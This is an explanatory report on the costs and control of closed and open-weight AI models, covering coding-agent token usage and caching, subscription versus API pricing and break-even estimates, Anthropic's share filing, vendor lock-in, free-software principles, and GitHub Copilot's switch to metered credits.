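# Closed and open AI models: what access costs, who controls it, and what open source means for software written with AI

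## How AI models are sold, hosted and licensed

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, including working program code. The maker of a closed model keeps it on servers that it controls or has authorised, and customers pay to send text in and get text back. The maker of an open-weight model publishes it as a set of files, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, while GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight. This difference largely determines who sets the price for programmers, who writes the rules of use, and who can switch the model off.

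### Weights, and why every answer costs something

The files hold the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets these numbers. A program runs vast amounts of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a much shorter program, the inference code, applies them to whatever text a user sends. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) gives Meta's LLaMA of February 2023 as an early case of a large company releasing both the code and the weights.

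The weights of a capable model take up a lot of space. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) ran it on a company's own machines. They used a compressed version that stores most weights in about four bits each, but the files still came to about 465 gigabytes, spread over four data-centre processors.

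An AI developer pays for training before the model has any customers, and the cost does not grow with the number of customers. Poleg, charting estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive single training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, but developers also spend money on the research that precedes a final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the cost of training is four to ten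 times as high when it includes all research and development computing as when it includes only the final runs.

Ordinary software is also expensive to develop. A word processor takes years of programmers' wages, but after that another copy costs almost nothing, and the buyer's own computer runs it. The GNU Project, which has developed free software since the 1980s, bases its philosophy on this ease of copying, which distinguishes programs from physical objects. Weights are just as easy to copy, but running them is expensive because the hardware has to read and multiply a huge quantity of numbers for every few letters of output. GLM-5.2, for example, uses about 40 billion of its weights each time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on AI pricing, traces the cost of an answer to processor time, memory bandwidth and energy, and notes that it falls when one machine serves many requests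 together. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) observes that the total cost of running models has grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the initial cost of training them. Because every answer costs something to produce, a company that sells AI for a flat fee has to worry about heavy users, which a seller of word processors does not.

### One request, from the editor to the model and back

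When a programmer types "fix the failing test" into a code editor, the text goes to a harness before it reaches the model. A harness is the program that turns a model into a coding agent by giving it tools, files and a loop to work in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Other harnesses work in much the same way.

The harness assembles a prompt. It starts with general instructions and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the programmer's computer, then adds notes on permissions and the folder in use, and ends with the programmer's sentence. The harness sends the prompt over the internet to a server, which cuts the text into tokens, units the size of a short word or part of one, and feeds them to the model. The model generates new tokens, and the server streams them back. These make up either a message for the programmer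 or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call on the programmer's machine, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt off again. The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message, which may take hundreds of rounds. The main product is the set of changed files on the programmer's disk.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to re-send the instructions, the earlier messages and every tool result with each new request. If each step adds *k* tokens, step *n* sends *nk* tokens, and all *n* steps together send *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each produce a conversation 100,000 tokens long, but the harness sends just over five million tokens in total.

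Caching removes most of this cost. After processing a prompt, the server stores its intermediate results for a while. Anthropic's default is five minutes, restarting at each use. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses those results and processes only the new part. If something near the top of the prompt changes, the server must reprocess everything after it. Switching models partway through a session also means reprocessing the whole prompt, because each model has its own cache. When a conversation nears the most text the model can handle at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

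Providers bill several kinds of token at different rates. Fresh input is text the model processes for the first time, and providers bill it as a cache write if the server stores the results for later. Cached input, or a cache read, is earlier text whose stored results the server reuses. Output is everything the model generates, including tool calls. The table shows the relative prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* beside the mix of tokens in ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The token mix comes from *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026). The engineer's main conversations totaled 993 million tokens.

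| Kind of token | Price, with plain fresh input as 1 | Share of the engineer's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, not stored | 1 | 0.02% |
| Fresh input, stored for five minutes | 1.25 | 4.9% |
| Cached input | 0.1 (less on some recent models) | 94.8% |
| Output | 5 | 0.4% |

A typical request in that record had 804 fresh tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. At the relative prices in the table, it costs as much as about 18,300 plain fresh tokens, and re-reading the cached tokens accounts for 84% of the charge. Without a cache, the same request would cost about eight and a half times as much. Peng and colleagues found a similar saving in practice, where caching cut the API bill for 28 days of one developer's work with Claude Code by 88.6%.

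The discount on cached text has a physical basis, because the server skips the first and heaviest pass over that text. The model still has to consult the stored results for every token it writes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that this takes 3.7 watt-hours for the typical request, and that processing the old text from scratch would have taken a further 9.3. Nobody has checked the energy model behind these figures against meters for prompts of this length, so they are better evidence of which step uses more energy than of how much each uses. The token counts are more reliable because they come from the provider's own records. They show that the average amount of old text per request grew more than fivefold between the start and the end of a session, so two people who ask for the same number of changes may run up very different bills, depending on how often they start a new session.

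### Five ways to get access

A free tier lets people use a model up to a limit without paying. The maker usually offers it in the hope that some users will pay later.

A subscription raises the usage limit for a fixed monthly fee. The limit is rarely a plain number of tokens. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) describe it as a stock of hidden credits, which each model and each kind of token uses up at its own rate. The customer sees only the percentage used in each five-hour and seven-day period. A provider can therefore give customers less usage for the same fee by making that percentage rise faster, and it doesn't have to announce the change.

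Customers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets other programs call the model directly, pay a published price per million tokens. This suits companies that build products on a model. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's revenue to such metered use and a smaller part to subscriptions. The maker limits how many requests an organisation may send per minute and decides how long a model stays on sale. Anthropic's price list marks Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 as retired, except on certain cloud companies' platforms. A closed model can therefore run on another company's servers, which gives customers a second seller but not a copy of the weights.

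Customers can also rent access to an open-weight model from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented hardware and sells the output. To a programmer, the service looks just like a model maker's API, but any number of companies can host the same model files. If one provider raises its price or drops the model, the customer can look for another that offers it. Frank Nagle, an MIT economist interviewed in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, likens these providers to Red Hat, which sells software and support built on the free operating system Linux.

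Customers can also download the weights and run them on their own machines. They then pay for hardware, electricity and labour instead of a fee per token. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, using the company's own machines removed the vendor's caps on requests, but the capacity of those machines became the new limit. The maker cannot take back published weights. Özcan and colleagues, who treat this mainly as a safety problem, point out that people can copy and share them indefinitely. The maker can, however, set conditions in a licence or keep the next version to itself.

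| Way of access | Who holds the weights | Who can change the price | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | The maker | The maker, by charging or by lowering the limit | The maker |
| Subscription | The maker | The maker, through the fee or the limit | The maker |
| API for a closed model | The maker, and any cloud company it has authorised | The maker or the cloud company | The maker or the cloud company |
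| Open-weight model from an inference provider | The provider, and anyone else who has downloaded them | The provider, in competition with others | The provider, but only on its own servers |
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | The user | Nobody who sells models; hardware and power have their own prices | The user |

In the first three rows, a price rise affects customers immediately because the model produces tokens at the moment of use, so nobody can stock up on them beforehand. Some sellers of coding tools buy access to a closed model through its API and resell it by subscription, which leaves their customers dependent on the decisions of both the seller and the model's provider.

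### Three things that "subsidy" can mean

People often describe AI subscriptions as subsidised. They may be comparing the subscription price with the API price, with the provider's computing costs, or with its total costs including research and training. In a hypothetical case, a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses tokens that would cost $500 through the API. The provider spends $80 on computing to serve those tokens, and the subscriber's share of research and training is another $60.

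The subscriber pays $100 for usage that would cost $500 at the API price, an 80% discount that anyone with the token counts can calculate. Outsiders cannot tell from the discount whether the provider loses money, because they do not know the margin in the API price. This subscriber pays $20 more than the computing costs, so there is no subsidy in the strict sense of a price below the cost of serving the customer. If the computing cost $150, there would be a subsidy, but the discount would still be 80%. When training is included, the provider is $40 short of its full cost. A company can operate this way for years if investors cover the gap, but someone still has to fund the training of the next model.

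The cost of serving a subscriber depends on what is counted. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) distinguishes a cost that includes gradually paying off the hardware from a marginal cost that excludes it, because the money for the chips has already been spent. By the marginal measure, a subscriber who uses an otherwise idle machine costs little more than the electricity. If the machines are full, though, the same subscriber may displace someone willing to pay the API price. A few people who use their whole allowance may each cost more than they pay, while the plan as a whole covers its costs because most subscribers use only part of theirs.

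Company accounts rarely show which case applies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount. The investment research firm Sacra cautions that the spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio does not give the profit margin on an answer.

### Lock-in and switching costs

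A low price matters less if the customer cannot easily leave when it rises. Switching costs are the money, time and lost work involved in changing supplier, and lock-in is the dependence that results. For example, Stallman observes in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that when one person used Skype, the internet calling program, the people they talked to had to use it too. Someone who wanted to leave could install another program in minutes for free, but would then have to persuade friends and colleagues to move as well. A supplier with locked-in customers can make its terms worse by roughly the amount of their switching costs before they gain anything by leaving.

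AI models can be hard to swap, even though they all take text and return text. Nagle told Eastwood that people "build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model" and refine it over time. The harness is part of that ecosystem. Peng and colleagues compared Claude Code, which they list as working only with Anthropic's models, with OpenCode, which works with models from many makers. Anthropic tunes its harness and models to fit each other, while OpenCode uses more general instructions for many of its models. A programmer may get better results from a harness and model tuned together, but will have more to replace when switching, because settings, habits and written instructions have to change along with the model.

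### The four freedoms, and what weights are not

The free software movement, which Richard Stallman started in 1983, came up against dependence on suppliers long before there were models to rent, and its answer was a test for licences. A program is free, in the definition given in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, if its users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
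- to study how it works and change it;
- to pass on copies;
- to pass on copies of their changed versions.

"Free" here refers to liberty, so a seller may charge for a copy. The freedoms must also be permanent, so a program does not qualify if its developer can revoke the licence from users who have done nothing wrong. Some free licences add copyleft, which bars anyone who passes the program on, changed or not, from adding restrictions that deny others the same freedoms.

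Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write. Before a computer runs a program, another program usually translates this text into what Stallman calls "a series of numbers", which the machine can process efficiently but a person finds extremely hard to follow. Someone who knows the programming language can find the line in an accounting program's source code that sets a tax rate and correct it, but making the same correction in the translated version is prohibitively hard. The GNU Project therefore defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes.

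Like a compiled program, a model's weights are a series of numbers, but they come from a training process rather than being translated from code that a programmer wrote. The nearest thing to their source is the training code together with the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, lists both among the things missing from a release of weights alone. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. But they cannot find the line responsible for a mistake or rebuild the model from the beginning. People disagree about whether such a release should be called open source AI.

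Users of a closed model have no copy to study, change or share. The server's operator controls the computing, as Stallman argues of online services in general. Using an open-source harness does not change this. OpenCode, for example, is under the permissive MIT licence, so programmers may read, change and share it, but when it sends prompts to a closed model, that model's maker can still withdraw the model or raise its price.

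## A $200 subscription that can use thousands of dollars of tokens

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Megalaa, Kan and Patel's work, measured how large a subscription's discount can get. It bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran agents on long coding tasks until each plan's weekly limit stopped them, and added up what the same tokens would have cost through the API. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, the old rule of thumb was that a $200 plan ran out at around $2,000 of tokens. SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 of tokens a month from Claude's $200 plan and $14,000 from ChatGPT's. The $20 plans yielded about $400 from Claude and $700 from ChatGPT.

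These are maximums at retail prices. A subscriber reaches them only by hitting the limit every week of the month, and then gets a discount of 97.5% on the $200 Claude plan or 98.6% on the $200 ChatGPT plan.

### When a subscriber costs more than the fee

If a token costs the provider less than its API price, a fee can cover some share of the plan's limit before the provider loses money. Let *F* be the monthly fee, *V* the API price of everything the plan allows, and *c* the cost of serving a token as a share of its API price. Someone who uses a share *u* of the limit costs the provider *u* × *c* × *V*. The provider breaks even when that equals the fee, at a utilisation of

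*u* = *F* / (*c* × *V*)

TechSpot gives SemiAnalysis's break-even points for the $20 plans as around 20% for Claude Pro and 11.4% for ChatGPT Plus. Solving for *c* gives 20 / (0.20 × 400) = 0.25 for Claude and 20 / (0.114 × 700) = 0.25 for ChatGPT. The companies have different models and suppliers, but the ratios match because SemiAnalysis measured *V* and assumed *c*. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (dshr, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the industry's finances, reports that SemiAnalysis assumed tokens sell for four times what they cost to generate.

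| Plan in June 2026 | Monthly fee | API price of full use | Serving cost of full use, at 25% | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | $100 | 20% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | $175 | 11.4% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |

The break-even points for the $200 plans are an inference that applies the 25% figure from the $20 plans. TechSpot and Tom's Guide both attribute the same two percentages to SemiAnalysis, so the firm probably did the same calculation. The percentages are half those for the $20 plans because the $200 plans offered twenty times the usage for ten times the price.

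The results depend heavily on *c*. If serving a token costs a tenth of its API price, Claude's $200 plan breaks even at 25% utilisation and ChatGPT's at 14%. If it costs half, the break-even points fall to 5% and 2.9%.

Willison (2026), a programmer, added up 30 days of his own use on a $100 plan from each company in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. At API prices, he had used $1,199.79 of tokens in Claude Code and $980.37 in Codex. He calls himself a moderately heavy user who does not run agents day and night. TechSpot gives the $100 plans the same break-even points as the $20 plans, which implies full-use values of about $2,000 for Claude and $3,500 for ChatGPT. Willison therefore used some 60% of his Claude limit and 28% of his ChatGPT limit, well past break-even on both, though these percentages are rough because his figures date from May and the limits from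 June. If serving tokens costs 25% of API price, his use cost the two companies about $545, and he paid them $200. He would be an unprofitable customer unless serving costs were below about 9% of API price.

### How Claude's plans overtook ChatGPT's

In June, ChatGPT's plans were worth 1.75 times as much as Claude's for the same fee. When SemiAnalysis repeated the comparison for its October article, Claude's plans were worth more for most work.

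The firm had also changed its method. A long coding task uses every kind of token at once, and a plan's hidden credits do not follow API prices, so the June results held only for that mix of tokens. Megalaa and colleagues now tested one kind of token at a time. To test cached input, for example, they repeatedly sent a prompt built to use as much of it as possible and as little as possible of everything else, and watched how far the provider's percentage meter moved. Doing this for each plan and model gave them a rate for every kind of token.

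Suppose a plan includes 1,000 credits. A million cached input tokens use one credit and would cost $0.50 through the API, while a million output tokens use 100 credits and would cost $25. A customer who uses all the credits on cached input gets tokens worth $500 at API prices, and one who uses them all on output gets tokens worth $250. Megalaa and colleagues conclude that a plan has no dollar value until someone specifies the model and the type of work.

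*AI*, a newsletter essay on the October results (Parekh, 2026), gives figures for the $200 plans. With each company's strongest model, the two plans were roughly even. OpenAI's ran out after about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's reached its cap on Fable 5.1 after about $2,485. That cap is half the plan, so the customer could still use the other half on other models. With the cheaper models that both companies recommend for everyday work, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 offered about five times the value of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

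Part of the reason was that in late September OpenAI halved the tokens in its $200 plan for every model. It also added a $500 plan, which held only about 21% more Astra usage than the $200 plan had before. Price changes also contributed. OpenAI lowered the API price of GPT-6.1 Sol without changing the token limits, so the same number of tokens was worth fewer dollars. Anthropic lowered its Opus prices too, but partly offset this by raising the Opus limits by about 20% on its Max plans and 50% on Pro. Price cuts cannot explain the whole gap because, as Parekh notes, it remains when measured in tokens instead of dollars.

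A lower ceiling also raises the break-even point. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it costs to serve Astra, but if it is 25% of the API price, a $200 plan with a ceiling of $2,897 breaks even at about 28% utilisation, compared with 5.7% in June. The models and the method both changed in between, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the most a single subscriber could cost OpenAI had clearly fallen a long way.

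### Light users, heavy users and reasons to accept a loss

Suppose ten people have Claude Pro on the June terms, where each subscriber who uses the full limit costs Anthropic $100. Nine of them use a tenth of the limit and one uses all of it. Together they cost Anthropic $190 and pay $200, so the light users' payments cover the loss on the heavy user. If a second person starts using the full limit, the cost rises to $280 and the plan loses money.

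The balance is harder to keep on a $200 plan, because people rarely pay ten times as much unless they have already used up the cheaper plan's allowance. Agents that work through the night also increase usage. In April, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from drawing on its flat-rate plans.

Neither company publishes its average utilisation, but Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can take up over 40% of its inference computing, the computing used to answer requests. Other customers would then supply 90% of the revenue and use at most 60% of the computing, so Anthropic earns about six times as much revenue per unit of computing from them. If serving those customers costs 25% of what they pay, serving subscribers as a group costs about one and a half times what subscribers pay, and the light users do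 not fully cover the cost of the heavy ones.

That result depends on subscriptions bringing in 10% of revenue, which may be too low. According to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026), Anthropic's share filing attributes about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 to customers who pay by usage, so up to 20% could have come from subscriptions. If subscribers brought in 20% of revenue and used 40% of the computing, serving them would cost only two thirds of what they pay, and the plans as a whole would make a gross profit. The two revenue shares cover different periods, and the remaining 20% may include other fixed fees, so 10% could still be right for October. On present evidence, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude subscriptions lose money overall.

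If they do, Anthropic may still have good reasons to sell them. Megalaa and colleagues treat the plans as a way to win customers. OpenAI has several times reset its subscribers' usage meters early as a gift, and the researchers attribute part of a recent surge in Codex use to the resulting goodwill. This also put pressure on Anthropic, which repeatedly withdrew planned cuts to its own limits. Tom's Guide adds that people who build their working day around a tool while it is cheap are likely to stay with it. A programmer who gets used to Claude Code on a personal plan may also ask for it at work, where the employer pays by the token.

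How much these subscriptions cost Anthropic depends on how much of its computing capacity is already in use. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and compares the company to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had so little spare capacity that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of computing by about $36 million.

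### Margins in the companies' accounts

The best public evidence on margins is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. It doesn't include a profit margin per token, so *c* has to be calculated from totals. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it also omits token volumes, revenue per token and cost per token. They want the Commission to require such figures, much as it requires oil producers to report the average price and production cost of a barrel.

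The operating results in Anthropic's filing are more useful than its net loss. The company reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash loss, recorded because the shares it owes to holders of convertible notes and similar contracts became more valuable as its valuation rose.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
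| First quarter | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, calculates that this was 48% of revenue, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. These costs include more than serving customers, so serving cost at most 48% of revenue across the whole business.

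A tighter limit applies to the customers who pay by usage. If they account for 60% of the computing and 80% to 90% of the revenue, serving them in the second quarter cost at most about a third of what they paid. The same calculation gives around 40% for the third quarter, which included expensive short-term contracts. SemiAnalysis's 25% is below both limits. Anthropic's accounts are therefore consistent with API prices of four times cost, which dshr calls implausible. They don't prove it, because the filing does not divide the computing bill between customers and training. It also does not disclose what Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue.

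Analysts' estimates of Anthropic's margin therefore vary widely. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. After the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* used 85%. The higher figure must exclude some of the computing bill, which alone took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Reported profit also depends on how staff costs are treated. Over the first half of the year, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules, but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion when it left out shares given to employees and some other charges.

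OpenAI has published no such filing, and Parekh did not expect its share offering until 2027. But the journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public in June 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for each dollar earned. Sales and marketing alone took $5.73 billion, so giving away computing to attract programmers is broadly in line with how the company already spends.

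### Whether the plans are subsidised

Almost any programmer who uses an agent regularly pays less with a subscription than at API prices. On the June figures, a Claude Pro subscriber saves money after using 5% of the limit, and a subscriber to Claude's $200 plan after using 2.5%. People who use less would save money by paying for tokens through the API, but their bill would no longer be fixed.

Strictly speaking, a subscription is subsidized only if serving the customer costs more than the fee, which depends on how much the customer uses it. Tom's Guide correctly points out that API prices are well above the provider's computing cost, so OpenAI loses far less on a heavy user than the $14,000 figure suggests. For a fully used Claude plan at $200, the gap between the fee and the API price is $7,800. With serving costs at 25% of the API price, Anthropic loses $1,800. If Palazzolo's 85% were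 the margin on API tokens, the loss would be $1,000. To break even, Anthropic would need to charge API customers 40 times what a token costs to serve, and OpenAI would need to charge 70 times. Both multiples are far higher than any in the published accounts. The heaviest users therefore do receive a subsidy, at least when the machines are busy enough for their use to have a real cost. Most subscribers probably don't, if Tom's Guide is right that the typical user stays well below the break-even point.

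It makes more sense to assess total cost, including research and training, for the whole company than for one plan. OpenAI's investors paid for more than half of what the company spent in 2025, which benefited everyone who used its models, including API customers. Anthropic's customers covered all of its operating costs in the second quarter of 2026 and very nearly all of them in the third.

Some sceptics put the losses much higher. dshr reports that estimates typically range from $8 to $14 of cost for each dollar of revenue. Both companies' accounts show much lower costs, at $2.60 per dollar of revenue for OpenAI in 2025 and about $1.03 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The estimates are more accurate for customers who use up a $200 plan. In June, again assuming that serving costs are 25% of the API price, such a customer cost about $10 per dollar of fee at Anthropic and $17.50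 at OpenAI. Estimates based on these customers are wrong if they assume that most customers are like them.

### The plans at the end of November 2026

By the end of November Anthropic had three paid plans for individuals, described in its *Plans & pricing*. The details of OpenAI's plans below come from Parekh's October account.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Usage | Access to the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
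| Claude Pro | $20, or $17 with a year paid in advance | More than the free tier | Fable only with paid credits |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro per week | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit |
| ChatGPT, $20 plan | $20 | About half as much Astra per dollar as the dearer plans | Astra |
| ChatGPT, $100 plan | $100 | 5 times less than the $500 plan | Astra |
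| ChatGPT, $200 plan | $200 | Twice the $100 plan | Astra |
| ChatGPT, $500 plan | $500 | 5 times the $100 plan, with a faster mode | Astra |

Claude's $200 plan no longer gives more usage per dollar than Pro. Its allowance fell from twenty times Pro's in June to ten times in November, at the same price. However, Anthropic has made the full allowance easier to use by removing Ultra's five-hour limit for customers who verify their accounts. Max and Ultra also include monthly API credits.

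A provider can limit its losses without raising its subscription fee by charging for a model by use, as Anthropic has done with Fable. When it launched Fable 5 in June, at about twice the API price of its Opus model, Anthropic planned to include it in all paid plans for only two weeks and then charge by use. Pro customers now pay for it that way. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis expects that a model as good as Opus 4.8, which was current in June, could eventually be profitable at around $20 a month, while the most advanced models might increasingly be available only at metered prices.

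Limits can also change from one week to the next. In November OpenAI told Codex users by email that its meter had been counting too little usage for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and that it had corrected the error. Gupta (2026) points out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that the email gave no figures.

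### What companies pay

Larger companies mostly do not get these discounts. Willison found that Anthropic now charges Enterprise customers $20 a month per person plus API prices for all their usage. Anthropic dates the change to November 2025, but many customers learned of it only when they renewed their contracts. OpenAI aligned its Codex charges with API prices in April 2026, first for new business customers and three weeks later for existing Enterprise customers. GitHub has also moved its Copilot coding assistant to metered billing.

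The average Claude Enterprise user who does not write code costs the employer less than $75 a month, according to Anthropic's share filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Coding agents and the most expensive models lead to much larger bills. SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that token budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. dshr quotes a newspaper report in which the head of a small company saw spending rise sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved the firm to token prices in May. In *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors*, a partner at a large venture capital fund told Palazzolo that five employees with usage-based Claude accounts were each costing the fund upwards of $1,000 a day. At that rate, one account spends the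 monthly price of Claude Ultra in under five hours.

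## GitHub Copilot's change from a flat fee to metered billing

On June 1, 2026, GitHub began metering its coding assistant, Copilot, for both individuals and companies. Individual programmers could still use Claude and ChatGPT for a flat monthly fee throughout the year. GitHub is a Microsoft company that runs a site where programmers store and share code. Copilot had 50 million users by July, according to Microsoft (2026).

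### From counted requests to credits

Copilot began as an assistant inside the code editor. Each plan later included a monthly number of "premium requests" for chat and agent work. A request to an expensive model counted as several. *Supreme Model Picker*, an unofficial guide to Copilot's models, gives a multiplier of 7.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The tool calls an agent made while carrying out a request did not count, so one instruction could set off a hundred rounds of reading, editing and testing and use no more of the allowance than a question answered in a sentence. People who ran out of requests could carry on with a cheaper model.

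On April 27, GitHub (2026) announced the end of this system. It said that Copilot had become a platform for long autonomous sessions, and that a quick question and several hours of agent work could cost the user the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the growing cost and called the arrangement "no longer sustainable", but its announcement gave no figure for its losses. It also expected metering to make the service more reliable and reduce the need to restrict heavy users. A week earlier, it had tightened the limits on individual plans and paused online sales of the Business plan. Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, links the expected gain in reliability to outages earlier in the year, which company officials had blamed partly on high-volume customers.

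Under the new system, each plan includes a monthly number of AI credits worth one cent each. GitHub counts the input, cached and output tokens of every interaction, prices them at the model's API rates and deducts the total. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, remain unlimited on paid plans. Subscribers who run out of credits can no longer fall back to a cheaper model, so they have to buy more credits, upgrade or stop. People who had paid for a year in advance stayed on the old request-based billing until their plans expired, but GitHub raised the multipliers.

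In April GitHub planned to match credits to the subscription price, so that the $10 plan would include $10 of tokens. Before the change took effect, GitHub responded to customer feedback by adding a "flex allotment" to the individual plans and introducing a $100 plan. Business customers got extra credits for the first three months.

| Copilot plan | Monthly price | Credits announced in April | Credits in July and August |
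|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 3,900 | 7,000 |
| Max | $100 | (new in June) | 20,000 |
| Business, per person | $19 | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| Enterprise, per person | $39 | 3,900 | 7,000 |

ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *GitHub Copilot* showed the same individual allotments on August 26. The extra business credits ended on schedule. In September the Indiana Office of Technology, which manages Copilot for the state's agencies, listed 1,900 credits per Business seat and 3,900 per Enterprise seat, 37% and 44% fewer than in August at the same price. Individual subscribers could face similar cuts. GitHub promises that the base credits will always match the subscription price, but it reserves the right to change the flex allotment, which makes up a third of Pro's credits and half of Max's, as model prices and efficiency change.

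### What one long session costs

The table prices a hypothetical agent session of about 130 requests at the rates in GitHub's *How model pricing works* in late November 2026. The session uses 19 million cached input tokens, one million fresh input tokens that the server stores for reuse, and 80,000 output tokens, which is close to the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues found in one engineer's work with Claude Code.

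| Model | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Total | Share of Pro's 1,500 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.80 | $10.00 | $3.20 | $17.00 | 113% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.90 | $2.50 | $0.80 | $5.20 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.19 | $0.13 | $0.04 | $0.36 | 2.4% |

One session with Fable would use more than the monthly credits of the $10 Pro plan. Pro subscribers can't run it anyway, because GitHub offers Fable 5.2 only on Pro+, Max and the two company plans. Pro+ covers four such sessions a month and Max covers eleven. At Luna's prices, Pro's credits would pay for 42 sessions. A weaker model may need more attempts to finish the same job, which would narrow the gap, but Luna would need almost fifty times as many tokens to cost as much as Fable.

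Credits can also buy more when model makers lower their prices. The same session costs $35.50 with Fable 5, the version Anthropic launched in June, mainly because its cached input costs five times as much as Fable 5.2's. A subscriber who switched to the newer model could therefore do about twice as much with the same credits.

### Budgets, caps and renewals

The best-known case of overspending, at Uber, involved other companies' tools. To encourage staff to use AI, Uber ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. The company had reportedly spent its whole budget for AI coding tools by the spring, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026), and it did not respond to a request for comment. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growth in Claude Code use with more useful features for customers.

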